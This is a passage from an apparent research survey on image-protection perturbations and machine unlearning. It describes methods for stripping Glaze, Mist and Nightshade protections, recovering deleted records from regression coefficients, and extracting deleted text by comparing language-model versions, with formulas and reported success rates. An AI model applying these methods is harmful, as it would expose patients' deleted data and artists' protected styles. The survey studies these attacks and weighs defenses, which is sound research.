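The bound holds for any training method, but only if the resulting weights fall within the certified neighborhood. Wang, Xue and colleagues call adversaries who meet this condition "certifiable" and say that almost all real attackers belong to a general group whose weights can be anywhere. For that group they offer only experiments, in which their perturbations held up better than earlier ones. They also assume that the adversary does not know the exact perturbation, which is false for any image the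 adversary has in both clean and protected form. An adversary who cleans the data with BridgePure and trains a new network could easily end up with weights outside the neighborhood, where the bound does not apply.

### Glaze, Nightshade and LightShed

The team behind Glaze also makes Nightshade, which is meant to disrupt a model's training on a particular subject. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nightshade* that earlier attacks typically had to poison close to 20% of the training set. An image generator may train on billions of images, but relatively few of them go with any one prompt, so a small number of poisoned pictures can change what the model draws for it. Nightshade is thus designed to work among clean images, without full coverage. It works only if developers train on the poisoned pictures, and developers who can recognize those pictures can leave them out.

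In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a detector using poisoned examples they made with the public tools. It recognized 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. A single model could also recognize images treated with different tools. According to the LightShed project page, Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total.

If a developer detects treated pictures and discards them, that may suit the artist, since many users of these tools want their work left out of training. The artist is worse off only if the developer can remove the treatment and train on the pictures.

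LightShed attempts this too, by learning from pairs of clean and treated images to estimate the perturbation and then subtracting it. Foerster and colleagues report that this effectively removes the protection, but an outside test was less favorable. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used LightShed to clean cat photos treated with Mist, then trained an image generator on the results. In more than 85% of comparisons, participants preferred pictures from a generator trained on photos that had never been treated.

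The researchers conclude that LightShed failed to remove Mist. But the participants showed no significant preference between clean images and images made from photos with Mist still in place. With only 15 participants in its first part, the study may have missed a real difference. Mist may also have done little harm in this test, and LightShed may have scored badly because it damaged the photos. The comparison doesn't show how well LightShed removes Glaze or Nightshade.

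### The makers' reply

The developers of these tools never promised permanent protection. According to its website, Glaze is "not a permanent solution," and a future algorithm could expose art that was safe when the artist posted it. Shawn Shan, the lead student on both projects, called the tools "far from future-proof" in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* and compared them to firewalls, which people use despite their flaws. In a statement quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), the Nightshade team said its goal is "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until licensing becomes a realistic alternative.

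This is a reasonable defense of a tool that requires little from artists and stops careless scrapers. The comparison with firewalls is weaker, because updating a firewall protects everything behind it, while updating Glaze or Fawkes does nothing for pictures that an adversary already has. The extra work for an adversary may also be small. Training BridgePure on CIFAR images took about 22.5 hours on one graphics processor, and the trained model can clean any number of similar images.

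### Removal without any clean copies

An adversary may not need clean copies at all. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, assumed that an artist had protected every image online. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, cleaned them with ordinary image-processing software, and fine-tuned a generator on the cleaned pictures. Annotators compared this generator's output with that of a generator trained on the unprotected originals. If the cleaning had worked perfectly, the annotators would have preferred the first generator's output half the time.

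The best single method added random noise to each picture and then ran it through a model built for enlarging images. Its median score was above 40% for all three tools. Even without cleaning, the annotators preferred 30% of the pictures made from Glaze-protected art, while Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. The gap is probably because Hönig and colleagues used a slightly different fine-tuning program. The annotators were online workers, and artists might be harder to satisfy.

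In its response, the Glaze team confirmed that the method did significant damage to version 1 but argued that it also destroys detail, especially in faces and textured art. The team released version 2.1, which is more resistant to the method. Wang and colleagues used BridgePure on that version in their test with five and ten pairs, and found that it preserved brushstrokes that other cleaning methods smoothed away. So pairs can improve the cleaning, even though an adversary can clean images without them.

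The warning about future algorithms does not fully address the criticism from Hönig and colleagues. They point out that their most successful methods used techniques already available when the protections were released. Anyone who tried those techniques could have copied a protected style from the first day.

Pleimling and colleagues needed even less expertise. They gave protected images to general-purpose image generators with a short written request to remove the noise. They tested this in eight case studies covering six protections, without adapting the generators to any of them. In one, they cleaned 19 Mist-protected pictures by Van Gogh and fine-tuned a generator on the results. A separate classifier placed Van Gogh among its top three guesses for the style of 74.6% of the new pictures, up from 1.3% without cleaning. INSIGHT, a specialized attack that uses photographs of the protected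 pictures as a guide, achieved 48.2%. The imitation was still far from perfect, since Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess only 4.1% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-4o did best in the cat study. Participants rated its results as better pictures of cats than those based on clean photos, which suggests that it redrew the animals to some extent. This doesn't matter if the adversary just wants pictures of cats, but it could be a problem if they want to copy an artist's brushwork.

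These generators learned what an image without added noise looks like mostly from other people's pictures. Several trained on collections such as LAION-5B, which contains billions of ordinary images. Protecting every copy of one artist's work does not change what they learned from those images. Pleimling and colleagues also found that larger and newer generators tended to remove protection better, so protection is likely to weaken further as generators improve.

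### Which failures would full coverage have prevented?

Full coverage would have prevented the repair of the CIFAR-10 network and blocked the most accurate version of BridgePure on photo collections, because both depended on clean images of the same kind. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, D-VAE removed most of the protection using only the protected data, by separating the perturbation from the picture. It restored accuracy to between 83% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and between 54% and 63% on CIFAR-100. BridgePure with 4,000 pairs scored 3 to 10 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 10 to 18 points higher on CIFAR-100.

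Protecting every copy of an artist's work would have done little to prevent these attacks. The Monet experiment and LightShed's detector needed only a public tool and some pictures to run through it, and the other methods didn't need paired clean and protected versions of an image. Full coverage would also have done little against the adaptive training that defeated face cloaks, because that training used photos of other people. Clean copies matter more to an adversary who wants the fine detail of a particular artist's style.

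### Limiting access to the tools

Wang and colleagues consider it impossible to keep every clean image from an adversary, so they propose making it harder to get treated versions to pair with them. A protection service could check a user's identity and require proof of ownership before treating an image. For art, it could register each style to one user and refuse to treat that user's pictures in any other style. They also advise against offline programs, since the provider can't control who uses them.

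Glaze runs offline so that artists don't have to send their work to anyone. The team keeps the source code secret to hinder attacks, but BridgePure needs only the program's output. WebGlaze, the online version, requires an invitation, which any human artist who doesn't use generative AI can request. The invitation requirement restricts who can use the service but doesn't establish who made each picture.

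Even a strict ownership check would leave gaps. An adversary could register their own style and make pairs from their own drawings, and the Monet result suggests that such pairs might work on other artists' paintings. With photos, the friend who took the birthday picture probably owns it and could legitimately have both the clean and protected versions.

The other proposal is to give each user a secret random setting, so that pairs from one account reveal less about images from another. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested something similar for face cloaks. Wang and colleagues applied one of five protections at random to each image, though they did not test secret settings. Mixing protections this way weakened them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already 62% before any cleaning, and cleaning with 500 pairs from the same mixture raised it to 93%.

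Secret settings might help more with photo collections than with paintings. On photos, a program trained on one protection was often poor at removing another. But BridgePure removed Glaze from paintings after learning only from Mist pairs, so a secret setting there would have to change the perturbation more than switching to a different tool does.

Neither proposal would stop removal without pairs. Pleimling and colleagues tried to make two protections survive their own cleaning method by including the image generator in the design of the perturbations, but both attempts failed. They recommend more research on changes that vary gradually across large areas of a picture, which are harder to mistake for noise. VINE, the existing watermark they tested that works this way, resisted their image generators better, but trimming the picture's edges by less than 1% destroyed it.

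## What does an earlier copy of a model reveal about the data it was made to forget?

An adversary who has a model from before and after a deletion can learn about the deleted data by comparing them, just as comparing the cloaked and uncloaked copies of a photo shows exactly what the cloak changed. Suppose a patient asks a company to remove her record from a model, and the company retrains the model without it. Apart from random variation in training, the two versions differ only because of her record. Anyone with both can study that difference to learn about her, so her deletion request can expose the information she wanted removed.

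### Recovering a record from a linear regression

The leak is easiest to see in linear regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results to predict an output. Training picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors.

Let x be the list of inputs in the patient's record, such as her age and blood pressure, and y the output that the model should predict for her. The matrix X contains everyone else's inputs, one person per row, and Y contains their outputs. The Gram matrix of these remaining records is G = XᵀX. The new coefficients, b′, satisfy

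G b′ = XᵀY

The old coefficients, b, had to fit the patient's record as well, so they satisfy

(G + x xᵀ) b = XᵀY + x y

Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives

G (b − b′) = x (y − xᵀb)

The old residual, y − xᵀb, is the patient's true output minus the old model's prediction. It is a single number, so multiplying the change in the coefficients by G gives the patient's inputs scaled by that number.

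For example, three records have inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and outputs 1, 2 and 6. The best coefficients for all three are (2, 3), which predict 5 for the third record and leave a residual of 1. Without that record, the best coefficients are (1, 2). For the two remaining records, G is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. The difference between the coefficients, (2, 3) − (1, 2) = (1, 1), is the deleted input.

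The difference equals the deleted record's inputs here only because the residual is 1. If the third output were 9, the old coefficients would be (3, 4), the residual 2 and the difference (2, 2), which has the right proportions but the wrong scale. Most regressions give every record an extra input that always equals 1, so the adversary can rescale the result until that entry is 1, then work out the residual and the deleted output. The method fails if the old model predicted the deleted output perfectly, because deleting the record then leaves the coefficients unchanged.

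The adversary needs both sets of coefficients and the matrix G, which depends on other people's private records. But it can estimate G from public records of similar people, as Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) did in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*. They trained models to predict income from US census survey data in three states, deleted one person at a time and retrained from scratch. Their reconstructions of the deleted records were nearly perfect, even though the adversary ignored the penalty on large coefficients used in training.

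These models had hardly memorized anyone's data. They explained only about 30% of the variation in income, and a standard attack on a single model could barely distinguish people in the training data from people outside it. A simple model can therefore be fairly safe until someone asks for their data to be removed.

Bertran and colleagues extended the attack to models that convert each input into features in a fixed way, so that only the last layer is trained. The adversary recovers the features of the deleted record and searches for an input that produces them. For other kinds of training error, a matrix of second derivatives replaces G, and the equation holds only approximately. The reconstructed images were often close to the originals, but the models were weak by current standards, with at most about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For one type of classifier, the attack did about as well as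 picking the public record whose prediction had changed most.

### Early attacks on classifiers

Some adversaries already have a record and only want to know whether it was in the training data. Working this out is called membership inference, and it can be harmful by itself. If a company trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

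*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to study this attack with two versions of a model. The adversary can query both versions and compare the probabilities they give for the record, but cannot see the weights. To learn how deletion changes these probabilities, the adversary trains its own models on similar data, retrains them without certain records, and trains a classifier on the changes.

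AUC measures the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen deleted record than to one that was never in the training data. Random guessing gives 0.5. For a decision tree trained on census records, an attack using only the old model scored 0.497, while an attack using both versions scored 0.882. But some models leaked very little. For a small neural network trained on the same records, the two-version attack scored only 0.506.

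In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the deleted images themselves. Their adversary has the model's weights from before and after unlearning, as a hosting company might. It treats the change in the weights as an estimate of the deleted image's gradient, then searches for an image whose gradient points in the same direction. This produced recognizable pictures after approximate unlearning, in which the developer adjusts the existing weights instead of retraining. After full retraining, the pictures were mostly unrecognizable unless the training set had 16 images or fewer.

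Users who could only query the model could tell which class the deleted images belonged to. Before the deletion, they constructed ten images per class that the old model classified with near certainty. Afterward, they checked which class had lost the most confidence. When the developer removed a whole class and retrained, this method identified the right class in nine cases out of ten. When the developer removed only about five images of a class, it was right in three cases out of ten after retraining and nine out of ten after approximate unlearning.

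### Extracting forgotten text from language models

Researchers have since turned to language models, where an adversary may be able to recover the deleted text word for word. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, assume that the adversary knows the beginning of a deleted passage and wants the rest. At each step, the adversary scores every possible next token v by

log q(v) = log p_new(v) + w [ log p_old(v) − log p_new(v) ]

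Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities from the two versions. A weight w above 1 exaggerates the difference between them, which favors tokens that became less likely after the deletion. The adversary considers only tokens with a reasonable probability under the old model, because otherwise the text can become incoherent.

Suppose the old model gives one word a probability of 0.5 and another 0.4, and the new model gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The old model alone would produce the first word. With w = 2, the score is equivalent to p_old² / p_new, which is 0.5 for the first word and 1.6 for the second, so the adversary picks the second word, whose probability fell when the passage was removed.

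Wu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a set of documents, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same pretrained models with a tenth of the material removed. They gave the adversary the first half of each deleted passage, or the question if the passage was a question and answer. The table shows the percentage of deleted passages for which the adversary reproduced the rest exactly.

| Material | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
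|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| BBC news | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Invented author biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Invented author biographies | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

A test of the new version alone would suggest that the deletion had worked almost perfectly. But much of the leak comes from the old version, an untreated copy that still contains what it memorized. Comparing the two versions adds only about 5 percentage points to the extraction rate for Llama 2 on news, but it more than doubles the rate for the smaller Phi-1.5 on news and biology papers. In another test, with artificial patient records, the adversary recovered 14% with the old version alone and 21% with both.

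*TRACE* (2026) removes the need to know how a passage begins. Its adversary has both sets of weights, which include a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In most of the models tested, unlearning changed these lists only for tokens that occur in the deleted text, so comparing the versions reveals which tokens to use. The adversary then builds passages one token at a time, keeping those with the highest values of

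(P_new − P_old) / P_old^A

P is perplexity, which is low when a model gives a passage a high probability. The exponent A grows with the length of the passage. A high score means the old version gives the passage a high probability and the new version gives it a much lower one.

With Llama 2 7B and batches of eight deleted passages, this attack recovered 90% to 96% of the passages exactly, across six approximate unlearning methods and two datasets. Ranking candidates by the old version alone recovered 8% to 38%. Compressing the new version to four bits per weight made almost no difference. On a smaller model, an adversary who could see only token probabilities recovered 55% of the passages, compared with 76% using the weights.

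Both studies fine-tuned models on small datasets, and in *TRACE* the models usually made five passes through the data. The smaller model's recovery rate was 84% after six passes and 51% after four. A passage that appears once in a huge pretraining corpus would probably be much harder to recover.

### Why retraining does not remove the leak

Retraining from scratch is the strictest form of unlearning, because the new model never uses the deleted data. Yet the attack on linear regression, the membership attack by Chen and colleagues and the text extraction by Wu and colleagues all worked after retraining without the deleted data, although Wu and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning.

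Retraining fully meets the usual standard for unlearning, but that standard doesn't cover what someone can learn by comparing the new model with the old one. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If a database publishes the exact sum of its entries before and after Alice deletes hers, the difference between the two sums is Alice's entry, even if the database recomputes the second sum from scratch.

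Retraining can still make some attacks harder. In one comparison in *TRACE*, the adversary recovered 51% of the deleted passages after approximate unlearning and 5% after retraining. Part of that 5% may come from what the old version had memorized, but the comparison did not include an attack on the old version alone. Neural networks vary randomly from one training run to the next, which partly hides the effect of the deleted data. Linear regression has no such variation, so retraining does not hide that effect.

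Deleting one person's data can also expose the data of people who stay. Suppose a service publishes the median of the entries 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and takes the lower of the two middle values when the number of entries is even. If Alice deletes her entry of 9, the median changes from 5 to 3, which is someone else's entry. Cohen and colleagues construct a more extreme task, in which an adversary who owns a few entries can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by deleting those entries one by one. They designed the task to prove that such exposure is possible, and they note that many existing unlearning algorithms may still be safe for those who stay.

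The risk to people whose records remain seems smaller in practice. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, membership attacks on those records scored below 0.6. But *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* finds that unlearning can make retained data more vulnerable, and describes an attack that sorts records into deleted, retained and never used. *Dual-View Inference Attack* argues that a user who requests a deletion is well placed to attack other people's data, because that user knows when to query the model before and after the change.

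### When only the new model is available

Providers can reasonably reply that they can take the old model offline when they deploy the new one. An adversary who becomes interested in the patient only after her data is deleted then has no old model to compare with the new one. This doesn't work if people have already downloaded the old weights, and employees and auditors can still compare versions that the company keeps in case it needs to undo an update.

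Adversaries can also save the old model's answers while it is still online. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who tried to extract a text before the deletion may have kept the token probabilities, and can try again with the new version. But this only works if they asked about the right person or passage before the deletion. For a model that only its provider can run, the reply therefore rules out many adversaries, but not those who saved the relevant answers in advance.

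*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* assumes the old model is gone and tries to work out from the new one which class it has forgotten. In face recognition, for example, a class could be all the photos of one person. For each class, one method constructs an input that the model should recognize as a typical member. The model's predictions tend to be less certain for the forgotten class.

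With access to the weights, this method judged 98% to 99% of classes correctly on average after a single class had been forgotten. It did at least as well on retrained models. With query access, the average was 77% to 78%. The paper compares these figures with 50% for random guessing, but that baseline is too low. If one class in ten is missing, an adversary who ignores the model and answers "not forgotten" for every class is right 90% of the time. The query attack was less accurate than that, so the results are convincing only for adversaries with the weights.

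Even a successful attack of this kind reveals only which class is missing and doesn't reconstruct any of the photos. According to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), language models can give similar clues, such as a standard refusal whenever a user asks about the forgotten material or an abnormally low probability for the deleted text. Suppressing a text too strongly may therefore draw attention to it.

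### Defenses and their costs

A provider can try to defend against the attack by limiting what users see. Chen and colleagues found that showing only the most likely class and its probability barely helped, with the attack's AUC staying at 0.90 or higher. Showing only the class lowered the AUC to about 0.5. However, customers then lose a useful measure of confidence, and Chen and colleagues warn that an adversary might be able to estimate the probabilities from repeated queries. Limiting outputs doesn't protect against someone who has the weights.

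Auditors may need the same information that providers want to hide. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* uses the difference in probability between the old and new versions of the model as evidence of deletion. It therefore adds a second step that hides this difference from outside queries.

Another option is to collect deletion requests and process them together. In linear regression, deleting two records gives

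G (b − b′) = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the old residuals of the two records. The adversary sees a mixture and can't separate it without knowing more. But if the adversary submitted one of the two requests, it knows that record and can subtract its part. For a logistic regression model, Chen and colleagues found that deleting 0.2% of the training data at once, instead of one record, lowered the attack's AUC from 0.972 to 0.842.

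Batching helps less with text, because an adversary can check each candidate passage separately. When developers deleted 128 passages at a time, *TRACE* still recovered 71% to 74% of them exactly. Batching also makes people wait until enough others have requested deletion. *UnlearnShield* (2026) argues that defenses which mix several items don't suit a request to delete a single image.

Developers can also train the new version on other data, so that the deletion accounts for less of the difference between the two versions. Hu and colleagues conclude that their defenses, including this one, make the model much less useful. But in their averages, one fine-tuning setting made the recovered images too blurry to count as a leak and raised accuracy by 17%. Training on other data seems less promising for language models. Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted,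 which more than doubled the cost of training but reduced extraction only slightly.

The defense with the firmest guarantee is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any one record. A training method M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ]

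With ε = 0.7, for example, including the patient's record can at most double the probability of any outcome. The guarantee still holds for her if an adversary sees both versions, provided the company retrains independently. The new model doesn't use her record, so anything the pair reveals about her comes from the old model, which the bound already covers. An approximate update computed from her record would need its own protection.

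In tests by Chen and colleagues, a slightly weaker form of differential privacy reduced the attack's AUC from about 0.97 to between 0.48 and 0.52. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that if the bound is strict enough, the company may not need to change the model to remove one person's influence. But for k records the standard bound weakens to kε. With ten records and ε = 0.7, the bound is 7, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 1,100. Differential privacy also doesn't make a model forget a subject it learned from many people's data.

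The noise can make a model much less useful. Wu and colleagues tried noisy training on a language model, without calculating a formal guarantee. When they added enough noise to remove most of the advantage of having both versions, the model was barely better on the retained text than before fine-tuning. In *TRACE*, noise in the unlearning step reduced the average overlap between the recovered and original text from 88% to 41%, but also weakened the forgetting.

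When a company keeps updating its model, people who stay in the data also lose privacy, because every version is trained on their data and the losses add up. Cohen and colleagues point to problems that an algorithm can solve accurately under differential privacy if it publishes one answer, but not if it has to keep publishing new ones as the data changes.

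## Does unlearning work when duplicates and paraphrases remain?

Unlearning is usually judged against a model trained only on the retain set, D_r. A method can fully meet this standard and still leave all the information from the deleted record in the model. Suppose a patient asks a company to remove her record, but her data also appears in a second file, which a research group copied from the hospital and reformatted. If the company deletes only the first file, a model retrained from scratch on D_r learns her diagnosis from the second. A faster method that matched the retrained model perfectly would also preserve the diagnosis, and one that erased it would, by this standard, have removed too much.

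The problem is probably common in models trained on web text, because near-duplicates often survive the removal of exact copies.

### Influence and knowledge

A company may be trying to remove the influence of one record or to remove a piece of knowledge. Retraining without the record removes its influence, because influence depends on what the model was trained on. The knowledge is gone only if the model can no longer produce it, regardless of where the model learned it.

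Even when developers leave data out from the start, a model can learn the same content from other data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data shows Mickey Mouse only in people's personal photographs. Its developers left out the copyrighted pictures, but the photographs served as untreated copies, and the model can still draw the character.

A request under European privacy law to delete someone's training data may concern only influence, but the patient probably cares about both.

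### Overlap inside the benchmarks

Researchers test unlearning on datasets divided into a forget set and a retain set, and they usually assume that the two don't overlap. In *LoTUS*, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption for MUFAC, a collection of face photos sorted into eight age groups. They compared image hashes and found identical pictures under different filenames in both sets. A model retrained only on that retain set was therefore still trained on some of the pictures in the forget set.

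The cleaned version has 5,513 pictures to retain and 1,062 to forget. Spartalis and colleagues don't report how many pictures they removed, so it is unclear how much the overlap affected earlier results. It probably made weak methods look better than they were, because researchers often score a method by how closely its model matches the retrained one. If the retrained model was also trained on some of the pictures to forget, a model that has unlearned nothing will match it more closely.

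Even after the cleaning, pictures in MUFAC's two sets were more alike than those in the other three collections. All nine unlearning methods matched a retrained ResNet-18 less closely on MUFAC than on the others. The similarity may explain this, as Spartalis and colleagues suggest, but MUFAC is also much smaller and its age groups are uneven.

Overlap has the opposite effect when researchers count what a model still knows. In *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) examined MUSE, a widely used benchmark of news articles and books. They used a program to break the texts to be forgotten and the texts to be retained into simple facts, each linking two names or things. About 32% of the facts in the forgotten news articles also occurred in the retained ones. For books, the figure was 34%.

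The researchers then used a language model to write questions about the facts in the forgotten news articles, and they tested models that had undergone unlearning on these questions. They counted a memorization case whenever an answer contained all the words of the reference answer. Dropping the questions about shared facts reduced the number of cases by 71% to 73%. When they instead counted any answer with the same meaning as the reference answer, the reduction was 58% to 59%.

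Some of this drop comes from asking fewer questions, 69,609 instead of 126,224. But the figures imply that under the first criterion, a question about a shared fact was about three times as likely to reveal memorization as other questions. The overlap therefore made unlearning look worse than it was, because a model that had learned an answer from a retained article was counted as failing to forget. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, that overlap leads researchers to overestimate unlearning, but this conflicts with the paper's abstract and counts.

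The methods still performed poorly after the correction. The model had 4,688 memorization cases before unlearning and between 3,702 and 4,853 afterward, depending on the method. These counts are rough, because only 76% of the facts extracted from the news were accurate in a manual check, and the program may have missed shared facts with different wording. Jiang and colleagues also didn't count cases for a model retrained without the forgotten articles, and such a model could have learned some of the same answers elsewhere.

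### Which measures break

Lu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *WaterDrum*, added duplicates to see which measures of unlearning would still work. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 8,000 scientific abstracts from 20 subject areas, treating each area as belonging to a different owner. They then added exact copies or paraphrases of one area's abstracts to the retain set and retrained the model without the originals. In the exact-copy test, the copies made up only 5% of the retain set. They ran a second test on questions and answers about invented authors.

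A good measure should be higher for retained texts than for deleted ones. The table shows how often this held for each measure when one text of each kind was chosen at random, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. ROUGE compares the wording of the model's output with the original text, KnowMem checks the model's answers to questions about the text, and Truth Ratio compares the probabilities the model gives to right and wrong answers.

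| Measure | Material | No duplicates | Paraphrases | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Abstracts | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE | Invented authors | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| KnowMem | Abstracts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Truth Ratio | Invented authors | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| WaterDrum | Abstracts | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| WaterDrum | Invented authors | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

KnowMem was no better than guessing even without duplicates, so duplication can't explain its failure. With exact copies, ROUGE failed as a measure of influence, but it correctly showed that the retrained model could reproduce the deleted abstracts, because that model had trained on copies of them.

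ROUGE gave a good result with paraphrased abstracts, but a low ROUGE score would not show that the model had lost the facts. The paraphrases had almost the same meaning as the originals but shared only about 65% of their wording, so ROUGE could show that the model had not trained on the original wording.

Lu and colleagues also put back part of the forget set before retraining, to see whether each measure rose in proportion to the amount put back. They scored this with R², which is 1 for a perfectly proportional measure and negative for one that fits worse than a constant. Membership inference scored 0.68 without duplicates, −14.5 with paraphrases and −286 with exact copies. Even paraphrases made it useless for estimating how much of the forget set remained in the training data.

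WaterDrum, the researchers' own measure, still works because each owner puts a different watermark in their texts before training. A detector then checks the model's output for that mark. If two owners have the same abstract, their versions carry different marks, so WaterDrum can identify which version the model learned from. It measures the influence of each owner's texts on the model and isn't designed to measure what the model knows.

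WaterDrum therefore also depends on coverage. If an unmarked copy that predates the watermarking is still in the retain set, the detector might find no trace of the owner's data even though the model has learned the content. If someone else reposts the marked version, the detector might still find the mark after the company has deleted everything it received from the owner.

Other researchers have also begun to design benchmarks around overlap between the two sets, as in *BLUR* (2025).

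### Copies planted on purpose

*Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu et al., 2025) describes an attack in which an adversary copies part of somebody else's training data and contributes the copies to the same training set. The adversary later asks the company training the model to delete the copies, tests the new model on them, and falsely accuses the company of ignoring the request.

To demonstrate this on CIFAR-10, the researchers added a pattern to both sets of images so that the network would learn to put them in a chosen class. The network put 99.98% of the adversary's images in that class before the deletion, and 99.96% after the company had deleted those images and retrained from scratch. An auditor who can only query the model would conclude that the company had not deleted them.

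The company can defend itself by searching for duplicates and deleting them too. Ye and colleagues made this difficult by training a program to alter the pixels of each image as much as possible while preserving the features a network uses. The company's search then found only about half of the duplicates.

The next table shows how much this partial search helped. A network that never trained on the deleted images should classify them about as accurately as new test images, so the gap in the last column should be near zero.

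| Stage | Accuracy on deleted images (%) | Accuracy on test images (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 84.1 | 69.1 | 15.0 |
| Retrained, about half of duplicates found | 75.9 | 68.8 | 7.1 |
| Retrained, all duplicates found | 69.5 | 67.7 | 1.8 |

Finding half of the duplicates had about 60% of the effect of finding them all. Unlike with unlearnable datasets, the effect didn't drop sharply when coverage fell just short of complete. But this is an average over hundreds of images, and a person whose duplicate the search missed probably gained little. Ordinary duplicates should be easier to find than these, which were designed to escape detection.

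Relabeling, which trains the network to give the deleted images wrong labels, takes less computation than retraining, but it did badly even when the company found every duplicate. It reduced accuracy on test images to 11%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Further training on the retained images raised test accuracy to 65.6%, but it also raised accuracy on the deleted images to 75.6%. No copies remained in the training data, so the 10-point difference must have come from information still in the weights.

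### Facts that return after more training

Information can also remain in a language model's weights after unlearning appears to have removed it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for this by retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts and asking it about others. They chose facts that could not be inferred from one another, so correct answers to the held-out questions had to come from information already in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every tested method that left the model's other abilities largely intact.

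In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) found that the new training data need not even be related. They made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget the answers to 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They asked each question in many different ways and counted it as forgotten only if every answer was wrong. Asking each question in just one way made forgetting look much more successful.

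The original model answered 76% of the questions correctly in at least one form. The table shows this percentage after unlearning, and then after further training on two kinds of data.

| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated data | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL-Div | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

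KL-Div seemed to have removed nearly all the facts, but training the model on unrelated material that didn't contain the answers restored more than half of its original score. The method had therefore hidden the facts without removing them.

JensUn, the researchers' own method, trains a model to answer "No idea" and changes it more gently at the start. It resisted much better, at least with the longer training. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten questions from two topics and asked about the other three. It answered 5% of those correctly after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. These results suggest that unlearning doesn't have to leave behind knowledge that is easy to recover. But the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't try conversations where a user builds up to a question over several turns.

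Recovery after further training doesn't by itself show whether the facts came from a remnant or from a duplicate. The ideal control would be a model retrained on D_r and then given the same further training. Let a_u be the unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten questions at the end, and a_r the control's. The accuracy due to the remnant is roughly

a_u − a_r

If a_r is high, the control learned the answers from duplicates in D_r, from the new training data, or by inference from other facts. Deleting duplicates would lower a_r, while a better unlearning method would bring a_u closer to a_r. For example, if a_u is 50% and a_r is 45%, even a perfect method would lower a_u by only 5 points, so the company would do better to look for duplicates.

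Retraining a large language model to measure a_r is usually too expensive. Testing on independent held-out facts, as Deeb and Roger did, avoids part of the problem because the model can't learn the answers from the new training data. This doesn't rule out duplicates in the original training data, but if a model fails a question and then answers it after learning unrelated facts, it must already have had the answer in some form.

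### Content supplied in the prompt

Even if a company deleted every duplicate and retrained from scratch, its chatbot could still discuss the deleted material when a user pasted it into the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning*. Language models can use information in a prompt without having trained on it, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. Shumailov and colleagues therefore argue that even exact unlearning cannot control what a model does when people use it. The user may have the untreated copy, or it may be on a website that the chatbot can search.

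How much this matters depends on the reason for unlearning. If a user pastes in the patient's whole record, the model reveals nothing new about her. The risk is greater when the model can add to what the user has. Someone with a technical manual may not understand it, and a capable model could explain the steps or correct mistakes.

Privacy can also suffer when a prompt contains only part of the deleted information. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who gives a retrained model someone's address and other public details. The model has learned from the records of similar people and correctly infers something about the person's health. Neither the training data nor the prompt contains a copy of the deleted record, so a search for duplicates would not prevent this.

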